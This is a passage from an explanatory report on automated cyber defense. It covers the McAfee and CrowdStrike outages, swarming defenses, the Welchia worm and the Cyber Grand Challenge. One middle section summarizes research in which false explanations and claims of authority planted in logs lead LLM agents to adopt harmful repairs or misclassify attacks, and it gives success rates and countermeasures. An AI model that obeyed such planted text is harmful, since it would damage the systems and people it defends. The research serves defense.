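The people had by far the lowest response costs. Their total was about a third of the best agent's against the exploratory attacker, but they did no better than doing nothing against the guided attacker. Only five people took part, and better information may explain part of their advantage, because they could read the alerts on a dashboard while the agents received a simplified version. The results also depend on the scenario's costs for each machine, which favored availability. Nyberg and colleagues conclude that their agents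 are still far from practical use, mainly because the agents react so strongly to false alerts.

### McAfee's update of April 2010

Quarantining a file normally affects the least of these responses, but a shared update can repeat the same mistake on thousands of machines. The antivirus company McAfee released such an update on 21 April 2010, as CBS News' *Anti-Virus Program Causes PC Reboot Mayhem* reported. Its virus definitions misidentified svchost.exe, a Windows file that runs many background services, as a virus.

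McAfee's program blocked and quarantined the file. Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* explains that this made computers running Windows XP with Service Pack 3 shut down. Bruneau (2010), in *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues*, reported that the computers then restarted repeatedly and lost all network access.

Many companies distributed virus definitions with a central management tool, which appears to have spread the faulty ones faster. The tool couldn't repair the damage because the broken machines were no longer on the network. In most cases someone had to go to each computer, start it in safe mode and copy in a corrective file. One administrator repaired some machines remotely with a startup script, but this worked only on those that still had svchost.exe.

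Nobody published a reliable total. AFP (2010), in *McAfee*, reported the company's initial estimate that the update had affected less than 0.5% of its consumer and business accounts. IOL's *Anti-virus program causes global havoc* judged from online posts that the number of computers was at least in the thousands and possibly in the hundreds of thousands. Some organizations were hit very hard:

- At one multinational company, 50,000 PCs kept restarting, according to a technology executive whom InformationWeek's *McAfee Bug Forces Massive PC Cleanup* cites.
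- The Mail & Guardian reported that the update hit 8,000 of the 25,000 computers in the University of Michigan's health system and medical school.
- About a third of Rhode Island's hospitals postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without traumas, as IOL reported.

McAfee released corrected definitions the same day and a repair tool the next day, and soon estimated that most affected systems were running again. It blamed a recent change to its testing environment. According to 404 Tech Support (2010), an engineer had altered that environment to match a government defense customer's, and nobody had restored it before McAfee tested the update.

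### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike makes the Falcon sensor, a program that watches computers for signs of attack. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) states that it released an update for the Windows version at 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024 to collect data on possible new attack techniques. The update crashed over 8.5 million Windows machines, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024).

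CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the update's detection rules, whose format had 21 input fields, and the sensor, which supplied only 20 values. The mismatch had done no harm since February because every earlier rule accepted anything in the 21st field, so the sensor never read it. One of the new rules required a particular value there. To check it, the sensor read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

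Several safeguards failed together. The program that checked new rules assumed the sensor would supply all 21 values. CrowdStrike's tests accepted anything in the last field, so they never triggered the error. The sensor didn't check the length of the list of values before reading from it, and the company didn't use a staged rollout for these rules.

The error was so destructive because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An ordinary program that reads the wrong memory usually crashes alone, but a kernel driver that does so can crash the whole machine. CrowdStrike's driver also loads early in startup, so a machine could crash again before anyone could repair it. By 29 July, ten days later, the number of Windows sensors online was back to about 99% of usual, within the normal weekly variation.

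### What the two failures have in common

McAfee's program compared files with a fixed list and applied a fixed response. CrowdStrike's sensor crashed while reading instructions about what to look for, without taking any response action. Neither failure involved a team of agents making decisions, so the two cases give no direct evidence about how well agents judge alarms or coordinate. But a team of defensive agents could share both weaknesses that made these failures so large.

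The first is common-mode failure, in which many machines fail at once because they share a component, model or update. If a wrong quarantine costs $100 on one computer, it costs about $5 million on 50,000 computers with the same virus definitions. The real cost is probably higher, because technicians can't repair them all at once and employees have no working machine to borrow. Diversity among machines limits the damage. According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*, Linux and macOS machines don't use the faulty file and were unaffected. Agents that all run on one language model would lack that diversity, although neither case tested this.

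The second is excessive privilege. McAfee's program had permission to quarantine a file that Windows can't run without. Forbidding it to touch such files would have prevented most of the damage, but would also have left a system file that really was infected in place until somebody dealt with it. CrowdStrike's decision to run its sensor in the kernel is easier to defend. The company argues that a kernel driver can detect malware that starts before ordinary programs do, and can block it directly. That is a real benefit, but it doesn't require the sensor to interpret frequently updated rules in the kernel without checking the length of a list.

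McAfee's failure also shows that an automatic response can disable the connection needed to reverse it. The quarantined file still existed, but the quarantine had cut off the network access an administrator would have used to restore it.

### How an attacker can make the defense do the harm

The decision rule assumes that evidence of an attack is genuine, so an attacker who can fake that evidence can choose whom the defense harms.

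Forged addresses are the simplest example. Internet traffic carries a source address that the sender fills in, and some networks let false ones through. An attacker could send suspicious traffic that appears to be from the office's payroll provider, and an agent that blocks every suspicious address would then cut off the provider. This works best with traffic that needs no reply, because replies go to the real owner of the address. A defense can therefore require a completed two-way connection before it blocks an address. It can also let blocks expire and exempt essential partners. Account lockouts have a similar weakness, since anyone who knows a username can enter wrong passwords until the system disables the account.

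Language-model agents can also be misled by false explanations. They read telemetry, the logs and measurements that a system records about itself, and *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an adversary can write to these records. For example, a website may log whatever a visitor types into a form.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, tested what happens when that text contains a plausible but false explanation of a fault, together with a harmful repair. They tested agents that diagnose faults in IT systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, on three test applications. The attacker had no special access. In 180 trials, the agents adopted the harmful repair 90% of the time on average. Some agents added accurate details about the system to the false explanation, which would make it more convincing to a person approving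 the repair.

Standard prompt injections, which are commands meant to override a model's instructions, were more obvious and all failed. The agents recognized about half of them as malicious. The less obvious attacks succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 96% of the time against GPT-4o. Current models may well be even harder to mislead, but these results can't show by how much.

Pasquini and colleagues then tested a countermeasure that replaces any text a user could have supplied with a neutral label, such as "User#12". None of the attacks succeeded against it, and the agents still did their normal work. The countermeasure could fail if the setup process misses a place where user text enters the logs, or if the attacker controls another input, such as one of the agent's tools.

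The researchers expect the same kind of attack to work on security agents, but they didn't test any. Their countermeasure may also work poorly for security agents. An agent that repairs a faulty website rarely needs to know what visitors typed, but a security agent often does, because the text may be the attack.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) put misleading text into synthetic security logs and asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify events, summarize them or recommend a response. Without defenses, the misleading text succeeded 26.6% of the time on average. Direct commands to ignore earlier instructions never got the model to classify an attack as harmless, but false claims of authority did so for 68% of attacks.

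Marking log fields as untrusted data lowered the attacks' average success rate to 17.3%. Combining the marking with a filter for suspicious phrases lowered it to 13.2%, and combining the marking with a fixed set of allowed answers lowered it to 11.8%. But when the attack text claimed false authority, the model misclassified 33% of attacks with the marking and fixed answers, compared with 15% with the marking alone.

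In these experiments, Pandey and Bhujang measured how often an attacker could hide an attack. The same channel could also carry a false report that a healthy machine is compromised, which could lead the defense to attack its own system, but they didn't test that.

If attackers can forge evidence, a high estimate of p is least trustworthy where a wrong response would do the most harm, because attackers would choose those targets. Before acting against the hospital server, the defense should therefore require some evidence that an outsider can't forge, however convincing the logs are.

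### Outages in 2025 and 2026

A limited search found no well-documented outage in 2025 or 2026 that an AI security agent caused by responding to an alarm. This is weak evidence that such agents are safe. Most organizations still require a person to approve the agents' actions, and a company that wrongly locks out some of its own employees has little reason to announce it.

The closest cases are a series of outages in November 2026 that hit Microsoft 365, US air traffic, several banks, Apple and a classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA). *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *Washington Sun* report, based on three unnamed sources, that bank executives and the NSA blamed the outages on hurried repairs of flaws that AI models had found. The number of repairs had grown, with Microsoft's monthly update fixing about 1,400 security flaws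 in October, up from about 170 a year earlier.

Forlini (2026) reported in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also linked faulty patching to the NSA and bank outages. In these accounts, AI found the flaws, but no AI agent detected an attack and decided to block or quarantine anything. One software executive told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. Human approval without that information offers little protection against a defense system harming the systems it defends.

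Walker (2026), in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, considers the outages probably unconnected, as did administration officials. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the company's 12 November outage to a hidden Windows defect that emerged when planned maintenance, redirected traffic and peak demand coincided.

TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) warns businesses about recent incidents with general-purpose AI agents and advises limiting their autonomy. These incidents belong in a separate category from errors by security agents. A coding agent that damages a database while trying to tidy it shows the danger of giving software too much access, but not how often a security agent mistakes an employee for an intruder. An organization would need that figure before letting a security agent act alone.

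## Swarming and self-spreading defenses that grow out of proportion

An estimate of the harm from one wrong response is useless if that response sets off a hundred more, and some defenses are designed to multiply. In a swarming defense, one agent's finding attracts other agents to the same machine. In a self-spreading defense, a program copies itself from one computer to the next. Both can cover a large network quickly without a central controller, but they can also grow far beyond what the original problem justified.

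Digital Ants, a swarming defense that Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) has worked on since 2006, has several built-in limits, while Welchia, a worm released in 2003 to remove another worm, had almost none.

### One episode in a swarm

In *Ant-Based Cyber Security*, Haack, Fink and colleagues describe Cooperative Infrastructure Defense, the version of Digital Ants that protects networks, which has four levels. A human supervisor sets policy and steps in when the agents can't resolve a problem. Below the supervisor, a program called a Sergeant oversees one enclave, a group of machines that a single organization owns and manages under one policy. Each machine, or group of similar machines, has a Sentinel that protects and configures it. At the lowest level, sensors called "ants" wander from machine to machine, each looking for one kind of evidence, such as an unusual number of open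 files.

In the 2011 test version, a sensor is a single network packet. It contains the sensor's type, age and direction of travel, but no program code. The Sentinel holds the code for each check and runs it when a sensor arrives, so a sensor can't bring its own program onto a machine.

Suppose a company has 400 computers in one enclave. The Sergeant arranges them in an imaginary 20-by-20 grid, so that each has four neighbors. An intruder's program on one computer is opening hundreds of network connections. Eventually a sensor that counts connections arrives there. The Sentinel runs the count, finds the result abnormal for this machine, and rewards the sensor.

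The rewarded sensor stops searching and leaves in a new random direction. It tags each computer it passes with digital pheromone, a decaying marker that points back toward the evidence. Other sensors that cross this trail usually follow it. Some check for different things, such as suspicious processes or a high processor load, and the Sentinel combines their findings to work out what is wrong. Sensors that find something also get a reward and lay their own trails.

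Several rules then shrink the swarm. A sensor lays pheromone for only a fixed number of steps, then wanders idly for a while, away from the place it has just reported. The trail evaporates unless other sensors renew it. Sentinels remove old sensors at random, with a probability that rises with age, and remove more where many have recently passed. Where sensors are scarce, Sentinels create new ones, preferably of types that have recently been useful.

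### What the prototypes showed

Haack and colleagues compared the swarm with a conventional design that keeps one detector permanently on every computer. Some of their figures come from *A Comparison of Static to Biologically Modeled Intrusion Detection Systems* (Williams, 2010). At a density of 75%, meaning three sensors of each type for every four computers, the swarm detected a threat about as fast as the permanent detectors and used 11% fewer processor cycles. Pheromone cut detection time by 34% compared with sensors that chose their next computer at random. Without it, the swarm would have been slower than the permanent detectors.

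These results are encouraging but preliminary. Haack and colleagues give no false-alarm rate and don't state how many computers these runs used. Wake Forest University (2009), PNNL's partner, described a test on 64 computers. PNNL's *DigitalAnts* describes an implementation on 64 Linux virtual machines that identified malware that was based on real worm code. PNNL put the project at technology readiness level one, the lowest level.

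The 64-machine network may also have been too small to test the idea properly. Fink and Oehmen (2012), in *Final Report for Bio-Inspired Approaches to Moving-Target Defense Strategies*, write that Digital Ants makes little sense on networks of fewer than about 100 machines. Even a few sensors saturate a network that small, so they hardly need pheromone to find anything.

The 2011 prototype had no protection against malicious users, and Sentinels couldn't verify that a sensor was genuine. An intruder who could send forged packets might therefore have laid a false trail and drawn the swarm away from the machine that mattered. The false trail would evaporate only if the intruder stopped renewing it.

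Fink and Oehmen later ran the system with up to 40,000 Sentinels, emulated on a cluster computer. Each typically took less than 1% of processor time, which is good evidence that the basic system needs little computing power at scale. But this test, the largest of Digital Ants, used only one kind of sensor, with a single target to find, and the researchers had switched off population control for simplicity. Population control is the system's most important safeguard, and they describe it as the feature that prevents the ants from causing a denial of service on their own network.

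The test did reveal a problem with a different limit, a one-second delay that each Sentinel originally imposed on every sensor to reduce traffic. Sensors queued up to leave, and some took nearly a minute to reach the next computer. Pheromone started at 20 units and Sentinels divided it by 1.1 every second, so it halved about every seven seconds and had practically vanished after a minute. To make up for the delay and get swarms to form at all, Fink and Oehmen raised the number of sensors to as much as ten times what simulations had suggested, which made the queues near the target even longer. When they removed the delay, far fewer sensors covered the network more evenly, and processor use hardly rose.

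Dividing the network into enclaves is probably a better way to contain growth. Crouse, White and Fulp (2011) found that smaller enclaves spread the sensors more consistently and gave faster responses. Sensors stay within their enclave, so a swarm in one can't draw sensors from another.

### When a swarm keeps growing

A simple model shows when an alarm sets off a swarm. Let k be the average number of extra sensors that one alarm attracts, and q the chance that each of them raises another alarm about the same evidence. The average number of further alarms that each alarm recruits is then

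$$R = k\,q$$

If R is below one, each round of alarms is smaller than the last and the activity dies out. The expected total, including the first alarm, is

$$1+R+R^2+\dots=\frac{1}{1-R}$$

If R is 0.5, one alarm leads on average to two in total, including the first. If R is 1.5, the tenth round alone has about 58 alarms on average, and the total by then is 171. Even then, a particular alarm may stop spreading because the first few sensors happen to find nothing.

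Crowding eventually stops the growth. Suppose it reduces recruitment in proportion to the number of active alarms, N, until recruitment reaches zero at some limit K. If R₀ is the value of R without crowding, then

$$R(N)=R_0\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right)$$

Growth stops when R(N) equals one, which happens at N = K(1 − 1/R₀). With R₀ = 2 and K = 60, activity levels off at 30 alarms. Crowding limits the swarm to that level, but the alarms continue for as long as arriving sensors keep confirming the evidence.

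Now suppose an employee starts a video call with many participants, and a sensor reports too many network connections. The alarm attracts five more sensors. On an infected machine, each might have a 40% chance of finding something, so R would be 2. On the employee's machine, each has perhaps a 10% chance, so R is 0.5. The swarm checks the false alarm and the response dies out, as the designers intended.

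A nightly backup is a harder case because it opens many files, uses the network heavily and keeps the processor busy all at once. Sensors that measure different things will all find something, so q may be as high as for a real infection. A swarm is of little use if one harmless cause can trigger most of its sensors. The Sentinel can still end the episode by classifying the findings as normal for that machine and withholding the reward, which brings R to zero. If it doesn't, it may also create more sensors of the types that were wrong.

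A false swarm uses some processor time, but the loss of coverage elsewhere may do more harm. If 30 of the enclave's 40 sensors gather at the backup server, ten remain for the other 399 computers. An intruder could start something conspicuous but harmless in one place to draw the sensors there, then work in another. The supervisor might not notice the swarm, because Fink and Oehmen still had no reliable measure of when one was forming.

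The sensors discussed so far only observe, but in another demonstration that Fink and Oehmen describe, digital ants carried configurations between 16 computers, which adopted and recombined the ones that scored well. The computers started with the same poor settings and ended with varied but uniformly secure ones. The method depends on a server that scores each configuration. If that server overrated a harmful setting, the ants would spread it, and every computer that adopted it could pass it on.

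### Welchia, the worm that installed patches

A worm is a program that copies itself between computers without anyone's help. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched the month before. Welchia, also known as Nachi, followed a week later, entering through the same flaw and a second one in Microsoft's web server software.

According to F-Secure, a security company, Welchia stopped Blaster if it was running and deleted its file. It then tried to download Microsoft's patch, but this didn't always work. It looked for the patch in only a few languages, including English, Chinese and Korean, so it apparently couldn't patch computers running in German or French. IT World Canada reported that Welchia restarted the machine to complete the installation and searched aggressively for other machines to infect.

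That search caused most of the damage. Welchia sent out pings, short messages that check whether a computer is there, and tried to infect the computers that answered. Weaver and Ellis (2006) explain in *White Worms Don't Work* that Blaster had scanned slowly, whereas Welchia's faulty scanner sent pings so fast that it congested the local network. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Increase in ICMP scans* recorded a remarkable rise in ping traffic within hours. A Symantec manager told ITWeb that the congestion was even preventing administrators from cleaning up after Blaster, the job Welchia was supposed to be doing.

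In the model's terms, R was well above one while unpatched machines were plentiful. Welchia ran only one copy of itself per computer, but it had no equivalent of crowding to slow the scanning when thousands of computers were already scanning. Traffic therefore grew with the number of computers running Welchia, whether or not any Blaster infections remained.

The motives of Welchia's author are uncertain. Hidden text in the program includes an apology and a declaration of love for a wife and baby. Weaver and Ellis doubt that the author meant well. They point out that Welchia opened a backdoor on infected machines, and argue that it installed the patch to keep competitors out. Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, relayed Symantec's warning that Welchia installed a file-transfer server and made some Windows 2000 machines unstable. Even if the author meant well, the machines'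 owners had not agreed to any of these changes.

### How much damage it did

Welchia reached the Navy Marine Corps Intranet at 3:05 p.m. on 18 August. Reports of the damage differ widely:

- Weaver (2003), in *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms*, cited a report that three quarters of the network was unusable. Weeks (2003), in *Navy Marine Corps Internet hit*, quoted another network operator who wrote that nobody could do useful work on it that day.
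- Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* reported that web services on 50,000 PCs came to a near standstill.
- Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) gave a figure of about 5,000 computers.
- EDS, the contractor that ran the network, told IT World Canada that there had been only "intermittent delays" in email and access to shared drives.

The two most dramatic accounts link to the same news article, so they count as one source. The figure of 5,000 is for the morning of 21 August, after more than two days of cleaning up. If each of the network's 96,815 users had one PC, the 50,000 PCs were about half of the total. Many of those may not have carried the worm, because congestion slows every machine on a network, and nobody published a count of infected machines more precise than "thousands". EDS had an obvious reason to play the problem down, but its statement that individual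 desktops still worked is consistent with the other reports. Most likely, around half the users lost most of their web access for a day or two, while the network never went down completely.

The Navy gained little from Welchia, because its antivirus software had already kept Blaster off the network and there was nothing to remove. The Navy had also been testing Microsoft's patch and was about to install it that week. A Navy captain told Route Fifty that earlier trouble with faulty patches had taught the service to test each one first, a step Welchia skipped. Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003) reported that the Navy's own clean-up restarted users' PCs and could lose unsaved work.

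At the State Department, the defenders caused much of the outage. Nextgov's *Worm hits State Dept* (2003) reported that after finding Welchia one day in September, officials cut the unclassified connections between Washington and its embassies at noon. Service gradually returned by 9 p.m. Consular staff couldn't check visa applicants against a database of more than 12.8 million records. According to *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*, the worm severely slowed communications but didn't damage the database system.

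CBS News' *Virus Shuts Down U.S. Visa System* reported that the outage lasted several hours and left the government unable to issue visas, but quoted the embassy in Seoul calling it "not a major problem". Nextgov reported that staff could still issue visas to applicants whose checks were complete. The time difference probably explains the embassy's response. Noon to 9 p.m. in Washington is 1 a.m. to 10 a.m. in Seoul, so the embassy would have lost only the start of its working day.

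### The expiry date

Welchia's one effective limit was that its author had programmed it to remove itself once the computer's clock reached 2004. F-Secure suggested setting the clock forward to get rid of it.

Lewinski (2004) wrote in *Nachi (was Re: New IPv4 Allocation to ARIN)* that Welchia had made up about half of all incoming traffic flows at one internet provider, and that ping traffic there had returned to its earlier level by mid-January. Van Dussen (2004) estimated in *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath* that people had cleaned only 20% to 30% of infected machines before Welchia's expiry date. Both accounts are individual operators' observations, but they agree on the timing. Welchia's expiry probably cleared more machines than people had cleaned in four months.

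An expiry date limits how long a mistake lasts but not how much harm it does before then, and four and a half months was far too long for a program that could congest a network within hours. The expiry date also didn't stop anyone from releasing another version. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Nachia B Worm, Microsoft XML* attributed scanning from about 70,000 additional sources in 2004 to a successor that installed patches and removed files left by another worm, MyDoom. eWeek's *Next-Generation Nachi Worm Offers Political Message* reported that the successor also carried a list of dates from Japan's wars. Blaster outlived the original Welchia and was still spreading a year after its release.

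### Would a better worm work?

A more careful author could fix the scanner, but Weaver and Ellis argue that a defensive worm would still usually arrive too late. They simulated a malicious worm on an internet with 300,000 vulnerable computers, each of which, once infected, tried 200 random addresses a second. There are 2³² possible addresses, so early on each infected computer infects others at a rate of

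$$\frac{200\times 300{,}000}{2^{32}}\approx 0.014\ \text{per second}$$

The number of infected computers then doubles about every 50 seconds. In simulations, Weaver and Ellis released an equally fast defensive worm once the malicious one had infected 30 machines, or 0.01% of the vulnerable computers. This gave the malicious worm a head start of about four minutes. Both worms grow at the same rate, so the malicious one keeps about 30 times as many machines until they run out of targets. The defensive worm should therefore end up with about 1 in 31 machines, or 3%, and in the median simulation it saved slightly less than that. It saves only half of the machines even if both worms start together.

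A faster defensive worm would do better, but Weaver and Ellis expect attackers to copy any technique that speeds it up. Releasing it sooner requires an automatic trigger, but the best worm detectors they knew of raised a false alarm about once a day, and each false alarm would release a worm when there was nothing to fight.

Restricting the worm to a list of approved addresses gives limited protection because many organizations use the same private address ranges internally. If an employee takes an infected laptop to another company, the worm may find addresses there that are on its list. Schneier (2005) adds in *Benevolent Worms* that nobody can shut down a self-propagating system when they discover a fault in it.

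Weaver and Ellis recommend patch management instead, in which each computer runs a program that accepts updates from its administrator. This covers only machines whose owners have installed the program, but it doesn't have to search for them, so it can be faster than any worm. If an attacker has disabled the program, patch management can't reliably rescue the machine, but neither can a worm. Central distribution can still deliver a mistake to thousands of machines at once, as happened with McAfee's update, but the administrator has a list of the machines affected.

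### Vigilantes and warrants

Routers, cameras and other connected devices often have no administrator, which has led vigilantes to intervene. Hajime, which appeared in 2016, entered such devices through default passwords and closed the network ports that the Mirai malware used to take them over. This protection lasted only until the device restarted. In 2017 BrickerBot went much further and made insecure devices unusable so that nobody could use them in attacks, though for the owners this was itself an attack. Its anonymous author is the only source for the claim that it disabled more than ten million devices.

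Governments sometimes enter other people's computers for a similar purpose, but they get a judge's permission and don't use a program that spreads. In April 2021 the FBI announced that it had removed web shells, which give intruders remote control, from hundreds of US email servers. It sent each server a command to delete one identified file. It didn't patch the servers or search for other malware, so the owners still had to do both.

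In December 2023, the FBI deleted malware from hundreds of US routers used by Chinese government-backed hackers and blocked the routers from contacting their controllers. An owner could undo the block by restarting the router, but that left it open to reinfection. Between August 2024 and January 2025, the FBI removed PlugX malware from about 4,200 US computers. French police and the security company Sekoia had worked out how to make PlugX delete itself, and the FBI tested the command before using it.

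The legal basis is a 2016 change to Rule 41 of the US Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. In a hacking investigation, one judge can authorize remote access to computers in many places if hackers have damaged machines in at least five judicial districts. Investigators must make reasonable efforts to notify the owners. The rule refers to searching, seizing and copying data but doesn't mention repairs. It offers no obvious basis for patching a computer that hasn't been hacked but might be. The warrants also expire, and the PlugX operation needed nine.

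These operations had limits that Welchia lacked. The FBI chose the machines in advance, removed known malware from victims' computers rather than retaliating against the attackers, and used commands that couldn't copy themselves, so R was zero. They were also slow. Five months is acceptable for removing malware that has sat on computers for years, but the worm in Weaver and Ellis's simulation would infect half of its 300,000 targets in about 15 minutes.

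## Machines patching against machines in the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge

Seven cyber reasoning systems, programs that find, exploit and patch software flaws without human help, competed in the Cyber Grand Challenge final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016. For more than eight hours, they defended their own network services and attacked each other's. DARPA awarded the top three teams $2 million, $1 million and $750,000 (DARPA, 2016).

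Patching a service took it offline for a while, so each system had to decide whether the risk of an attack justified the outage. Five of the seven systems scored lower than a system that did nothing would have.

### How a round worked

DARPA released 82 services during the final, each a small program with at least one planted flaw. About 15 were in play at a time, and all teams started with identical copies. The final had 96 scored rounds. According to *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017), a round lasted at least five minutes and a service stayed in play for at least ten rounds. In each round, each team's system could submit a patched version of its own copy, an exploit against a rival's copy, or rules for filtering network traffic. DARPA's computers installed the patches and launched the exploits.

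The contest tightly limited what the competing systems could reach. Their network was isolated, and Computerworld reported that a mechanical robot lifted disks out of the contest area so that officials could follow the game without a connection. The services ran on DECREE, an operating system that DARPA built for the contest. It had only seven system calls, while Linux has more than 300. GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge* points out that this design also made the systems useless as weapons if they escaped.

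DARPA let rivals download every patched program, to rule out patches that worked only because nobody could see them. The systems made little use of this access. Team Shellphish considered rivals' programs too dangerous to analyze in depth, because they might contain code that crashed the analysis tools. In *House Rules*, Price, Zhivich and colleagues (2018), who designed the scoring, found no case in which a system exploited a flaw that a rival's patch had accidentally introduced.

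### What a patch cost

For each service in each round, a system earned

$$\text{score}=\text{availability}\times\text{security}\times\text{evaluation}\times 100$$

The availability score ranged from 0 to 1. DARPA tested whether the program still did its job and how much extra time and memory it used, then took the worse of the two results. Overhead of up to 5% carried no penalty. The security score was 2 if no rival broke into the service that round and 1 if any did. The evaluation score started at 1 and rose by one sixth for each rival, out of six, whose copy of the service the system exploited.

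A perfect round was worth 400 points. A service left untouched earned 200 if nobody broke into it and 100 if somebody did. Fielding a patch set availability to zero for one round, so the service earned nothing. Price and colleagues wanted this penalty to reflect how costly downtime is in real organizations.

Suppose a service has ten rounds left and a system has no exploit for it. The system could apply a patch that stops every attack but slows the program enough to reduce availability to 0.85. The patched service scores nothing in the first round and 0.85 × 2 × 1 × 100 = 170 in each of the other nine.

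| Choice | Total if nobody would attack | Total if a rival would break in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the flaw | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Patch with no slowdown | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Patch with availability 0.85 | 1,530 | 1,530 |

The slow patch gains 530 points under constant attack but loses 470 if no attack comes. More generally, let T be the number of rounds left, A the availability after patching, and q the share of those rounds in which a rival would break into the original program. A secure patch pays off only if

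$$q > 2-\frac{2A(T-1)}{T}$$

With ten rounds left, the patch with no slowdown is worth deploying only if attacks come in more than 20% of rounds, and the slow one only if they come in more than 47%. A patch that halves availability is never worth deploying, even under constant attack. Isolating the hospital server involves the same kind of tradeoff, except that here DARPA's scoring rules fixed the relative value of security and availability.

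The systems didn't know exactly how many points they would lose for overhead, because DARPA kept the formula secret to stop teams from gaming it. Price and colleagues concede that this led some teams to model it wrongly. The services were also so small that one extra page of memory could reduce availability to zero.

### The system that did nothing

DARPA published the data from every round, and an independent analyst used it to calculate what a system would have scored if it had connected and done nothing. The analyst gave this idle system 200 points per service per round, or 100 if an exploit for that service succeeded against anyone in that round. The total was about 258,500 points, enough for third place and its $750,000 prize.

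The table combines the scores with Team Shellphish's count of successful attacks.

| System | Score | Services it broke into | Services on which rivals broke in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | 270,042 | 11 | 16 |
| Xandra | 262,036 | 4 | 14 |
| *Idle system (calculated)* | *258,500* | *0* | *up to 20* |
| Mechanical Phish | 254,452 | 15 | 12 |
| Rubeus | 251,759 | 6 | 15 |
| Galactica | 247,534 | 9 | 16 |
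| Jima | 246,437 | 2 | 18 |
| Crspy | 236,248 | 6 | 17 |

Team Shellphish's Mechanical Phish broke into the most services and lost the fewest, but finished behind the idle system. Xandra broke into only four services. Its designers report in *Xandra* that it ranked first in security and second in availability, which was enough for second place overall.

The analyst gave two caveats. The calculation assumes that DARPA scored every round correctly, which the analyst couldn't fully audit. Also, some exploits that would have worked against an idle system may have failed against every rival because all of them had patched. The data don't show how often that happened.

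The second caveat could change the ranking, but only if the idle system would have suffered many more break-ins than the published totals imply. Those totals imply 259 break-ins out of 1,422 chances, counting each service once per round, and the idle system would have needed 41 more to fall behind Mechanical Phish.

Team Shellphish also made a harsher assumption, that once anyone had exploited a service, the idle system would also lose it in every later round. The idle system would then have scored 255,678 points, still narrowly third. The team also argued that few rivals would have withheld exploits because all their opponents had patched, since Mayhem patched only ten programs. That is reasonable, though those ten may have been the programs that others were attacking.

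### How Mechanical Phish patched its way to third place

Team Shellphish then recalculated its own score under other strategies:

- If Mechanical Phish had kept attacking but never patched, it would have scored 267,065 and come second.
- If it had patched each service only after launching its own exploit against that service, it would have scored 271,506 and won by about 1,500 points.

The second strategy is based on a guess that if one system can exploit a flaw, others soon will. Both figures are calculated as if the rivals would have played exactly as they did, and the team calls the exercise fantasy. Still, "never patch" would have scored 12,613 points more than the actual result, so by this estimate the patches did considerably more harm than good.

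The team had chosen to patch almost everything because it expected rivals to exploit about 70% of the services, roughly the share that had crashed in the qualifying round. The real figure was 20 of 82, or 24%. According to *Mechanical Phish* (Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues, 2018), the team settled on this strategy only a few hours before the start, encouraged by how well its patches seemed to work.

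Mechanical Phish's patches performed worse than its team expected. In earlier tests, fewer than 2% had broken a program or slowed it unacceptably, so the team dropped most of its testing. In the final, the system produced patches for 78 services and had to withdraw 17, ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much. A timing error also made it submit some patches more than once. It lost about 17,000 points to downtime alone.

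Even patches that stopped every attack would have gained the idle system at most 9,500 points. It lost 25,900 points to break-ins, and patching all 82 services once would have lost it about 16,400 in downtime. An average loss of about 3.5% in availability would have wiped out the 9,500-point gain.

Patching only in response to an attack would have been much better, as Price and colleagues also conclude, but a system first has to notice the attack. A crash could mean a successful exploit, a failed one or a bluff. One system generally waited for signs of a break-in, but then kept its patches even when they reduced availability to zero. At the last minute, its team had removed the code that responded to poor availability.

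Mechanical Phish lost the most points in an episode that began in round 39, when it patched one service. Over the next two rounds, the measured performance of all its other patched services dropped sharply. Mechanical Phish responded by withdrawing every patch, which caused more downtime and brought back the original flaws. It scored 1,048, 1,160 and 1,600 in rounds 40 to 42, while the idle system would have earned 2,900 in each. The total shortfall of almost 4,900 points was larger than the final gap between the two systems.

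Price and colleagues appear to describe the same episode. They attribute a series of mistaken patch withdrawals to one service, which used so much processor time that it slowed the others on the same machine. Mechanical Phish evaluated each patch by its service's performance and could not detect that the slowdown had another cause, so it withdrew patches that were fine.

Rubeus, which the defense company Raytheon built, had similar trouble. Computerworld reported that one of its patches used so much processor time that it slowed other services, and that Rubeus later removed the patch and left the flaw open. Removing it may well have been the right choice under the scoring rules, but a better patch would have avoided the problem.

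### Mayhem leaves flaws in place and then stalls

Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, patched much less readily. It generated several candidate patches for a program and replayed test cases to measure the overhead each would add. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) explains that if a patch added more than 5% overhead, it could be better to keep running the original, flawed program unless someone seemed to be attacking it.

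Mayhem judged that risk by how quickly it found a bug itself. Team leader Alex Rebert told Vamosi, in *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, that if Mayhem found a bug within seconds, it patched on the assumption that others would find it too. Rivals still broke into 16 of Mayhem's services, compared with 12 of Mechanical Phish's. Under DARPA's scoring, Mayhem gained more from reduced downtime than it lost from the additional break-ins.

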